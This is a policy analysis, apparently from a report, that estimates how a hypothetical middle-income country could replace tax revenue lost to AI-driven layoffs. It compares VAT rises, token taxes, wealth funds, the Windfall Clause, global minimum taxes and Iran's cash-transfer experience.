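Mayors who let street vendors keep selling give them a valuable benefit. Vendors in Lima told Holland that selling on central streets was worth about $1,560 a year to them, while the city's largest formal welfare programme paid poor families about $115. More than two-thirds of the local politicians she interviewed avoided enforcement because of the social harm it would cause, and poor voters said they were less likely to back politicians who cleared the streets.

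Forbearance would be tempting after mass layoffs because it needs no register, payment system or new tax. If permission to trade were worth as much to each of the invented country's 2 million displaced workers as it was in Lima, its total value would be $3.1 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion for payments of $50 a month. The actual value would be much lower, because a good street corner is worth less when twice as many people sell on it. Shops that pay rent and tax would also lose some customers.

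Tolerating informal work can do more for employment than strict enforcement, as the comparison of Brazilian regions after the tariff cuts suggested. But a vendor with permission to sell still has no sick pay or pension, and a new mayor can send the police back. Holland argues in a later book that forbearance helps people whom formal welfare has failed but also keeps them excluded from it.

In Colombia, many poor families live on land that they occupied or bought informally, and politicians have found it cheaper and more popular to legalise these settlements than to build homes. In survey results that Holland and Schneider cite, 74% of lower-class respondents supported giving titles to illegal settlements, while 52% of the poor supported spending on public housing. Similarly, if a government tolerated street trading for several years after an AI shock, fewer people might ask it for unemployment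 benefits.

### Protests in Kenya, Indonesia and Nepal

Protests in three middle-income countries since 2024 show how quickly a government may have to abandon a decision.

| | What set off the protests | What the authorities withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, June 2024 | A finance bill to raise about 346 billion shillings ($2.7 billion) in tax | The whole bill |
| Indonesia, August 2025 | New perks for members of parliament while living costs were rising | Some of the perks |
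| Nepal, September 2025 | A ban on social media platforms | The ban, after which the prime minister resigned |

Kenya's bill is most relevant to what a government could collect after an AI shock. It would have raised about 2% of GDP, more than three times what the invented country loses in the moderate shock. The government dropped a planned VAT on bread before the vote, but protesters broke into parliament on the day the bill passed, and police killed dozens of people in the wider unrest. The next day, President William Ruto refused to sign the bill. His government then cut spending and borrowed more, and later that year it brought back some of the tax measures.

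Indonesian authorities have backed down on increases in VAT and property tax, two of the more promising sources of revenue after job losses. At the end of 2024 the government limited a planned VAT rise, from 11% to 12%, to luxury goods. In August 2025 the district of Pati, in Central Java, cancelled a property tax increase of up to 250% after a public outcry.

Governments can still raise taxes after unrest. Sri Lanka raised VAT two years after protesters drove out its president, when it had already defaulted and depended on the IMF. Kenya also had an IMF programme, but it had not defaulted, and its voters had less reason to believe there was no alternative to higher taxes.

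Protesters in all three countries in the table forced concessions from the authorities, but none won a new system of unemployment benefits or a large number of jobs. A president can refuse to sign a bill in a day, but setting up a benefit takes money and administrative capacity. Protesters could therefore block the taxes needed to fund payments to displaced workers more easily than they could secure the payments.

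GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* suggests that a shortage of stable, well-paid work lies behind much of this anger. It cites a World Bank estimate that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, but those countries will create only about 400 million jobs. That gap comes mainly from population growth and would exist without AI. Many countries with the same shortage had no uprising, so joblessness alone can't explain why these three did.

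None of the protests was about AI either. Protesters can press a president not to sign a specific tax bill, but layoffs by hundreds of private firms and foreign clients involve no single decision to reverse. Still, the protests show that young, urban people can organise through their phones without a union. Many of the workers who would lose their jobs to AI, or never be hired because of it, are also young and urban.

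### Whether rulers would still need workers

People can also put pressure on a government that depends on their work. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) sets out an argument that automation would weaken this pressure. Historically, elites needed a productive workforce, so they had reason to pay for schools and infrastructure, and workers could demand better government in return. If machines do the work, elites no longer have that reason to invest and workers lose their bargaining power. AI surveillance could also weaken protest by making it riskier to organise.

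East Asia's history supports part of this argument. Haggard and Kaufman describe authoritarian governments there that repressed unions and offered little social insurance, yet expanded primary, secondary and vocational schooling because export industries needed productive workers. A similar government whose exporters used AI instead of workers might have spent less on schools.

The Latin American programmes for outsiders are evidence against this argument. Governments there gave pensions to millions of people who were past working age and had no labour to withhold, but who could vote. Where elections are competitive, votes can replace labour as a source of influence, so the argument is more worrying for countries where elections are controlled or absent.

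### The comparison with oil states

Oil states offer a partial test, because oil can fund a government that depends little on its citizens' work or taxes. Ross's (2013) review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Because oil money can pay for an army as well as subsidies, these rulers may survive by deterring coups as much as by keeping the public quiet.

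However, countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia and Norway had different political histories long before either exported oil. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that go back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its oil income grows. Haber and Menaldo found no such tendency.

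Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014) and argued that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that a pronounced resource curse appears from about 1980. During the 1970s many developing countries took control of their oil industries from foreign companies, so the profits began to go to governments. Lall used a different method to fill gaps in the data and also found the negative relationship only after the nationalisations. The later evidence favours Andersen and Ross, but it concerns transitions away from dictatorship and is little help in judging whether oil weakens an established democracy.

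If control of the profits matters most, most middle-income countries would not become like oil states. Even if all the wages that firms saved in the severe shock became taxable profit at home, the invented country would collect $18 billion a year in tax on it, about 16% of its total revenue, whereas Iraq gets roughly 90% of its revenue from oil. If the savings went abroad, the government would depend even more on taxing what its citizens earned and spent.

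Countries that supply minerals for computing hardware are closer to the oil case. Rethink Priorities describes how unregulated rare-earth mining expanded in Myanmar after the 2021 military coup to meet demand from China's semiconductor industry. The revenue passed through ethnic militias and helped finance the military government.

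## How proposals to tax AI and share its profits fare in middle-income countries

The invented country's government loses $3.3 billion of tax a year in the moderate shock and $16.7 billion in the severe one. Economists, AI companies and campaigners have suggested several ways to raise or share money as AI replaces workers. Most of these people were thinking of rich countries, where tax offices can see almost everyone's income, or of the United States, where the largest AI companies are based.

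### Moving from wage taxes to consumption taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money after transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work. They calculate the most that a government could collect from wages. Output in their model is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and a is capital's share of income. A wage tax at rate t discourages work, so labour falls to (1 − t)^e times its untaxed level, where e is the labour supply elasticity. The government collects t(1 − a)Y. Output shrinks as people work less, so revenue is proportional to

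t (1 − t)^(e(1−a))

Revenue peaks when t = 1 / (1 + e(1 − a)), and at that rate it is this share of GDP:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5.

| Capital's share of income (a) | Rate that raises most revenue | Ceiling on wage tax revenue (% of GDP) | Revenue from a 15% tax on all labour income (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 82% | 37 | 6.8 |
| 0.80 | 91% | 18 | 3.0 |
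| 0.95 | 98% | 5 | 0.8 |

No government would charge 82%, so they all collect far less than the ceiling. The fall in the ceiling is still a fair guide to how much revenue would fall, because revenue from an ordinary 15% tax falls only slightly faster. Korinek and Lockwood add that AI would probably make output much larger, so wage taxes could shrink as a share of GDP and still raise more money. A country that imports its AI can rely on this less, since much of the extra output may belong to foreigners.

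The invented country starts in the table's first row because its formal and informal workers together earn $270 billion, or 45% of GDP. A third of that income is informal, so the government collects only 4.5% of GDP from wages. Informal work also lowers the most it could collect. A formal worker would lose 60% of her pay by going informal, so by the logic of Besley and Persson's model the government could take at most 60% of formal wages, or 18% of GDP. That is half of Korinek and Lockwood's figure, and the severe shock would cut the maximum to 9% of GDP. In practice, employers would start moving staff off the books at much lower tax rates.

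Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments should rely more on taxing consumption. They show that a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, since either way people can buy a fifth less. Consumption taxes therefore reach people who live off capital, without penalising saving. They also reach informal workers who shop in registered stores.

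Middle-income countries already get about half their tax revenue from goods and services, so for them this advice means raising a tax they already depend on. Suppose the invented country's 8% effective rate on spending comes from a 16% VAT that reaches half of what households buy. To replace the lost revenue, the government would have to raise VAT to about 18% in the moderate shock and about 26% in the severe one, close to Hungary's 27%, the highest standard rate in the world. Both figures assume that nobody responds by buying more from market stalls.

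Korinek and Lockwood expect administrative difficulties, evasion and home production to limit consumption taxes. Laid-off workers have more time to cook and look after children, which governments cannot tax. To compensate, a government can charge higher rates on goods that people use alongside untaxed activities, as some already do for goods that informal businesses use heavily. Economists have treated this as a minor issue in rich countries, but evasion in middle-income countries is already large enough for it to matter.

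In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks the move to consumption taxes would be fairly easy because VAT is already common. He calls the displacement of workers the bigger problem. He doubts that a universal basic income would solve it, and suggests large negative tax rates that would top up what people earn from work. This would be hard to run in the invented country, which has no record of what 27 million people earn after the moderate shock. People who now hide their earnings from the tax office would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

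Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant stage, in which autonomous AI systems own most capital and use much of the output for their own goals. Taxing human consumption would then raise too little, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital. A higher tax slows the growth of that capital. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's welfare relative to this year's, so a β of 0.96 gives a rate of 4%. But a government can only tax capital within its reach, and most data centres and AI companies are in a few rich countries and China.

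### Taxing AI by the token

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on these bills. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe $0.10 for every $1 it charged a customer. The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the model runs, so countries with no AI industry would also get revenue.

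Companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they billed. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, check the numbers in up to three steps:

- The cloud provider compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
- If that fails, the company pays a standard amount based on average use for that type of model and language.
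- As a last resort, auditors get access to the model itself.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet made either of the first two steps work, so auditors would need access to the models from the start. A company could also serve a cheaper model than the one it sold, or generate hidden reasoning tokens that outsiders can't count. If the same firm is both the cloud provider and the AI company, it would be checking itself. Middle-income governments would find all of this harder, because the cloud provider's records may be in a country where their officials have no authority.

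Suppose firms in the invented country spend on AI a tenth of what they save in wages, which is $1.8 billion a year in the moderate shock. A 10% token tax would raise $0.18 billion, or about 5% of the lost revenue. Replacing all the lost revenue would take a rate of about 185%. Firms would still come out ahead, spending $5.1 billion on AI and tax to save $18 billion in wages. But at that rate a bank would save money by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, or by having a foreign affiliate do the work. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as an unsolved problem and suggest an international registry of advanced chips.

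The proposal would raise less than the $0.18 billion because it exempts business use. If 5 million households in the invented country each spent $10 a month on AI, a 10% tax on their use would bring in $0.06 billion a year, less than 2% of the loss. Governments can already collect something similar through VAT. A 2024 Philippine law, for example, requires foreign digital companies to charge the country's 12% VAT, which they can do without counting tokens. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend taxing households' AI use through VAT.

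The reason for exempting businesses is that a tax on what firms use in production changes how they produce, which lowers output, while a tax on final purchases doesn't change how they produce. But Korinek and Lockwood report a result from Korinek and Stiglitz that weakens this argument for poorer countries. When redistribution is costly, a government may do better to discourage technology that replaces workers, even if this lowers output to some extent. Redistribution is costly in a country that can't find the people it wants to pay. A tax on business use would also raise costs for outsourcing firms that compete with firms abroad, so the government would probably have to refund it on exports, as it does with VAT.

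Taxing AI where people use it wouldn't help countries that lose outsourcing work. If an American bank cancels its call center contract in Manila and has software answer the calls, the United States would collect the tax because the bank is there.

A percentage tax also raises less as AI gets cheaper. Irwin and colleagues prefer it to a tax on computation, partly because a more efficient model would use less computation for the same work, so less tax would be due. But their tax is a share of the bill, so if the company passes on half the saving in lower prices, the government also loses some revenue.

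The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of large digital companies, and in 2025 Canada withdrew its digital services tax and India dropped its levy on online advertising. Irwin and colleagues think a regional coalition could better resist this pressure, and cite the European Union's data protection and AI laws as examples. Few groups of middle-income countries have a market as large as the EU's or a common tax policy. VAT is safer because it applies equally to local and foreign suppliers.

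### Public wealth funds

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, according to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. After ten years the public would own about 22% of each company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the large AI companies, according to Hale's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (2026). Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) values that stake at $7 trillion, or about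 $20,000 for every American.

A government can tax AI companies and share their profits only if it has authority over them. OpenAI's document is mostly about the United States, though The Decoder quotes a line from it that solutions "must ultimately be global". An American fund that paid American citizens would not pay a clerk in Manila whose employer replaced her with AI software.

A middle-income country could take shares in its own companies, since banks and telecoms firms would also gain from replacing staff. If the invented country's listed companies were worth 40% of GDP, Altman's levy would give the government $6 billion of shares in the first year. At a 4% return, those shares would pay $0.24 billion a year, rising as the government collected more shares. But the levy would take 2.5% of every shareholder's stake each year, so foreign investors could choose to buy shares elsewhere.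 If the levy applied only to listed companies, large family-owned firms could avoid it by leaving the stock market.

The government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance because they pay most if AI is more transformative than expected, which is also when wage tax revenue would fall. Suppose the invented country invested $6 billion, or 1% of GDP, before the layoffs. If the shares tripled in value, the $12 billion gain would cover the moderate revenue loss for more than three years. If AI fell short of expectations and the shares halved, the government would lose $3 billion but would probably have fewer displaced workers to support. If the country's currency fell, the shares would be worth more in local money.

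This insurance has to be in place before the shock, and few middle-income governments have spare money. Paying 2 million displaced workers $50 a month from a 4% return would take a fund of $30 billion, or 5% of GDP. Paying the 10 million displaced in the severe shock would take $150 billion. Cameron also objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind existing sovereign wealth funds. Norway, for instance, saved revenue from oil that the state already controlled. A country without such revenue has to tax or borrow first, and borrowing to buy shares could leave it with a debt it couldn't repay.

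The Philippines' Maharlika Investment Fund started in 2023 with about 75 billion pesos ($1.3 billion) from two state-owned banks. A 4% return would yield about $52 million a year, or roughly $120 for each of the 420,000 agents in the earlier example of American restrictions.

A wealth fund also needs honest managers. American prosecutors allege that officials of Malaysia's state fund 1MDB and their associates misappropriated more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015, when Malaysia's government was more capable than those of most other upper-middle-income countries. Paying returns directly to citizens would give more people a reason to watch the managers, but the government would need a way to pay every adult.

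### The Windfall Clause

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020, when nobody could say which AI companies would become very profitable. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary share of world output. Signing costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

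The table applies this schedule to a single company, assuming world output of $120 trillion and an equal payment to each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Total donation | Per person | Invented country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | $0.60 | $0.06 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $1.30 | $0.13 billion |
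| $3.6 trillion | 3% | $491 billion | $60 | $6 billion |

If profit reached $3.6 trillion, the hypothetical country's share would be enough to pay all 10 million workers displaced in the severe shock $50 a month. The most profitable companies of the mid-2020s earned a little over $100 billion a year, which is around the level where payments start. Two million clerks could lose their jobs long before any company's profit passed 1% of world output.

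Competition would also cut the payments. If ten companies each earned 0.3% of world output instead of one earning 3%, they would give $24 billion in total, about a twentieth as much. If they competed harder, they might pass the gains on to customers through lower prices and owe nothing. Customers in poorer countries would benefit too, but cheaper software would do little for a laid-off clerk.

The windfall clause is voluntary, and a company that promised 20% of a trillion-dollar profit would have a strong reason to challenge the promise in court or move the profit to a business it didn't cover. Katya Klinova, a UN official who works on AI for humanitarian aid and development, points out that redistribution depends on powerful companies and governments continuing to share. She also wants people to keep political power even if their work matters less. Korinek and Lockwood are more favourable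 because windfall clauses, unlike taxes on capital, don't discourage investment.

Somebody would also have to distribute the money, and the clause leaves the details open. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, was founded to work on such questions. An international trust could give the money to governments, so it wouldn't need to build a payment system, but it would rely on those governments to pass the money on. It could also pay people directly by phone, but then it would need a list of them and a way to stop anyone from registering more than once. Either way, it would use much the same identity records and bank accounts as governments used in 2020.

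### Iran's national cash payment

Iran has tried something close to a national dividend. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low. The price of rationed petrol rose about fourfold and that of diesel about ninefold. In return, the government paid more than 70 million people, over nine-tenths of the population, 455,000 rials each a month, then worth about $45. The payments cost around 6.5% of GDP. Paying every adult in the invented country $50 a month would cost a similar share of GDP, 7%.

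The government had first planned to pay only poorer households and asked families to declare their incomes. Many people disputed the results, so it paid almost everyone who applied. It put the first payments into people's bank accounts before prices rose and let them withdraw the money on the day the new prices began. Families had the money before their bills went up, which probably helps explain why there were no large protests.

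The payment was worth about 29% of the median household's income, large enough that people might have stopped working. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared people in households that relied more on the payment with people in households that relied less on it, and found no general reduction in work, though some people in their twenties may have worked less. This is good evidence that a dividend wouldn't cause people in a middle-income country to stop working en masse, but it comes from people who could still find jobs.

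Inflation did more damage, because the government kept the payment at 455,000 rials while consumer prices rose by about 21% in the first year after the reform, 30% in the second and 35% in the third. After three years the payment bought less than half as much as at the start. Most recipients were still getting 455,000 rials a decade later.

The payments weren't the only cause. Higher fuel prices fed into the price of everything else, and in 2012 international sanctions cut oil exports and the rial collapsed. But the payments cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap, which increased the amount of money in circulation. A government that printed money to pay people displaced by AI would run the same risk. Raising the payment in line with prices would protect recipients only if revenue kept up.

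A dividend paid from abroad in dollars would be less inflationary, because the country could use the dollars to import more goods. But it might raise the value of the country's currency, which would make outsourcing firms more expensive for their foreign clients. At 1% of GDP, as in the last row of the windfall table, this effect would probably be small, since the invented country already absorbs remittances worth 5% of GDP.

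Few other countries could raise as much as Iran did by ending subsidies, because its government had goods of its own to sell. Iran also found the payment hard to withdraw. When the government asked better-off people to give up their share in 2014, fewer than 3 million did.

### The global minimum tax

An existing international tax, the global minimum tax known as Pillar Two, could apply to large AI companies. Under its rules, multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay tax of at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in a country, a government can charge a top-up tax to make up the difference.

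The country where the group earned the profit can collect the top-up first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. Since January 2026, American groups have been exempt from the last two forms of collection, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement* (2026). They still owe any domestic top-up tax, which Danes (2026), in *Pillar Two*, describes as the main way for countries to protect their own tax base.

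Suppose a foreign group runs a call centre in the invented country, makes $50 million profit and pays only 5% tax because of a government tax break. The top-up is about $5 million. With a domestic top-up tax, the invented country collects it. Without one, a Japanese group might pay it to Japan, while an American group could keep whatever is left after the US government's own minimum tax. Viet Nam has had a domestic top-up tax since 2024, and Brazil and Indonesia since 2025.

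Replacing workers with AI would slightly increase the tax such a call centre owes. The rules exempt profit worth about 9% of payroll in 2026, so a subsidiary that halved a $20 million payroll would have about $0.9 million more profit subject to the top-up tax. But the tax would collect little from AI suppliers. A company that sells software from California and has no office in the invented country books no profit there to top up. The invented country would mostly be taxing the outsourcing firms it is trying to keep.

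The global minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion worldwide in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of all company tax, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. More than 60 countries and territories apply it. The revenue share was around a third of the roughly 9% the OECD had earlier forecast, as reported in Tax Journal's *OECD revises international tax reform revenue expectations*. Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026) that the costs are large compared with this revenue. However, the OECD (2026) compared firms covered by the tax with firms outside it and found that covered firms' tax rates rose, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment in the first year. One year is too short to rule out slower effects.

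Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%. It roughly estimates that this would raise at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue. If countries shared this in proportion to GDP, the invented country would get about $2 billion, or 60% of what it loses in the moderate shock. Under the present rules, the money instead goes to countries where groups book their profits or have their headquarters, and the American exemption would exclude many of the most profitable AI companies.

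The Windfall Trust accepts that tax officials will be sceptical, but replies that its plan is long-term, that governments change, and that crises have made unlikely ideas possible, as the pandemic did with cash payments. This may be true of a severe shock in rich countries, but a country that lost its call centres while the rest of the world prospered would have no such crisis to point to.

### Taxing profits where the customers are

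Pillar One, the other half of the same tax deal, would have done more for countries without AI companies. It would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. Countries would divide a quarter of each company's profit above 10% of its revenue, in proportion to its sales in each country.

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $200 billion and profit of $60 billion. Its residual profit is $40 billion, of which countries would share a quarter, or $10 billion. The invented country produces about 0.5% of world output. If it also accounted for 0.5% of the company's sales, it could tax $50 million of the shared profit, which would raise $12.5 million at a 25% rate. Ten such companies would bring in $125 million, about 4% of the moderate loss. The Windfall Trust would increase the share from a quarter to as much as half, which could double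 this revenue.

Low- and middle-income countries would gain most from Pillar One relative to the company tax they already collect, according to a forecast reported in Tax Journal. American objections have stalled Pillar One. In autumn 2026, the countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD asked the organisation to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

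Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where they have a majority. Talks on a UN tax convention, which Nigeria and other African countries started, are under way in Nairobi until 10 December 2026. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, reports that one of the convention's protocols would cover cross-border services, including digital ones, and that the final texts are due at the General Assembly in September 2027. Only eight countries voted against the terms of the talks, but one was the United States, where most of the large AI companies are based, and it has said it will reject the outcome.

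The advocacy group Tax Justice Network estimates that the proposed UN tax convention could help countries recover nearly $400 billion a year. Reddy notes in *New study shows proposed UN tax convention could see countries recover nearly $400 billion* (2026) that the European Union and the United Kingdom would gain most and are among the convention's strongest opponents. Poorer countries would gain less, but the money would matter more to them. Bajpai cites estimates that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets, compared with 9% in rich countries.

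A protocol on services could let a government make local firms withhold tax when they pay a foreign AI supplier. At a 10% rate, a bank that owed $1 million for AI would send the supplier $900,000 and the tax office $100,000. This would raise the same $0.18 billion as a token tax on business use, without counting tokens or relying on foreign cloud providers. Banks already file accounts and are few enough to audit. However, many existing tax treaties forbid such a tax unless the supplier has an office in the country, and suppliers might add it to the price. Like any tax on AI bills, it would also miss self-hosted models.

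### Sharing AI instead of money

AI companies could also share the technology itself by offering it free or cheaply in poorer countries. Klinova thinks access is necessary but not enough. Companies have little reason to develop products that only poor people need, so an AI system able to discover drugs might never be used on diseases found mainly in poorer countries. Cheaper goods may not end poverty either. Smartphones are common in poor villages with dirt floors and no sanitation.

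Free AI subscriptions worth $20 a month for each of the 2 million people displaced in the moderate shock would be worth $480 million a year at list prices, but recipients could not spend them on food. A subscription might help a former clerk run a small business. If her former employer's competitors also got cheap access, it would help them cut staff.

Most informal workers would gain less. Klinova argues that low productivity in informal work and services is one of the main obstacles to development, and that language models are unlikely to be decisive in raising it. A woman selling meals, for example, needs reliable electricity, cheaper ingredients and customers with money. Klinova would fund AI that communities design around their own problems, through something like DISHA, a UN programme that brings companies, researchers and aid agencies together. She lists high prices, weak support for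 many languages, poor internet access and missing data among the barriers. These are partly problems of state capacity, since governments license phone networks, collect statistics and run schools.

Governments may be the best place to start, because AI that helped a tax or benefits office would be useful even if few citizens used it directly.

### What each proposal would raise and need

The amounts in the table are yearly totals for the invented country under the moderate shock, which cuts its tax revenue by $3.3 billion a year.

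| Proposal | Possible yearly amount | What the country itself needs | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise VAT from 16% to 18% | $3.3 billion, if shoppers don't switch to untaxed sellers | Registered shops, invoice checks and enough public support | Nothing |
| Token tax on household use | $0.06 billion | Registration of foreign suppliers | Audits by cloud providers |
| Withholding tax on firms' AI bills, at 10% | $0.18 billion | Audits of large firms | Changes to tax treaties |
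| Wealth fund worth 1% of GDP | $0.24 billion at a 4% return | $6 billion to invest before the shock, and honest managers | Open stock markets |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing at today's profits; $6 billion if one company earns 3% of world output | Identity records and a way to pay people | Companies that sign and keep their promise |
| Minimum tax of 25% | Up to $2 billion if countries shared it by GDP, much less under present rules | A domestic top-up tax and auditors who understand multinationals | Agreement among most large economies |
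| Taxing profits where customers are | $0.13 billion from ten large AI companies | Officials able to check companies' sales figures | American consent, or a UN treaty that companies' home countries accept |
| Free or cheap AI | No revenue | Internet access, electricity, and data in local languages | Companies willing to provide it |
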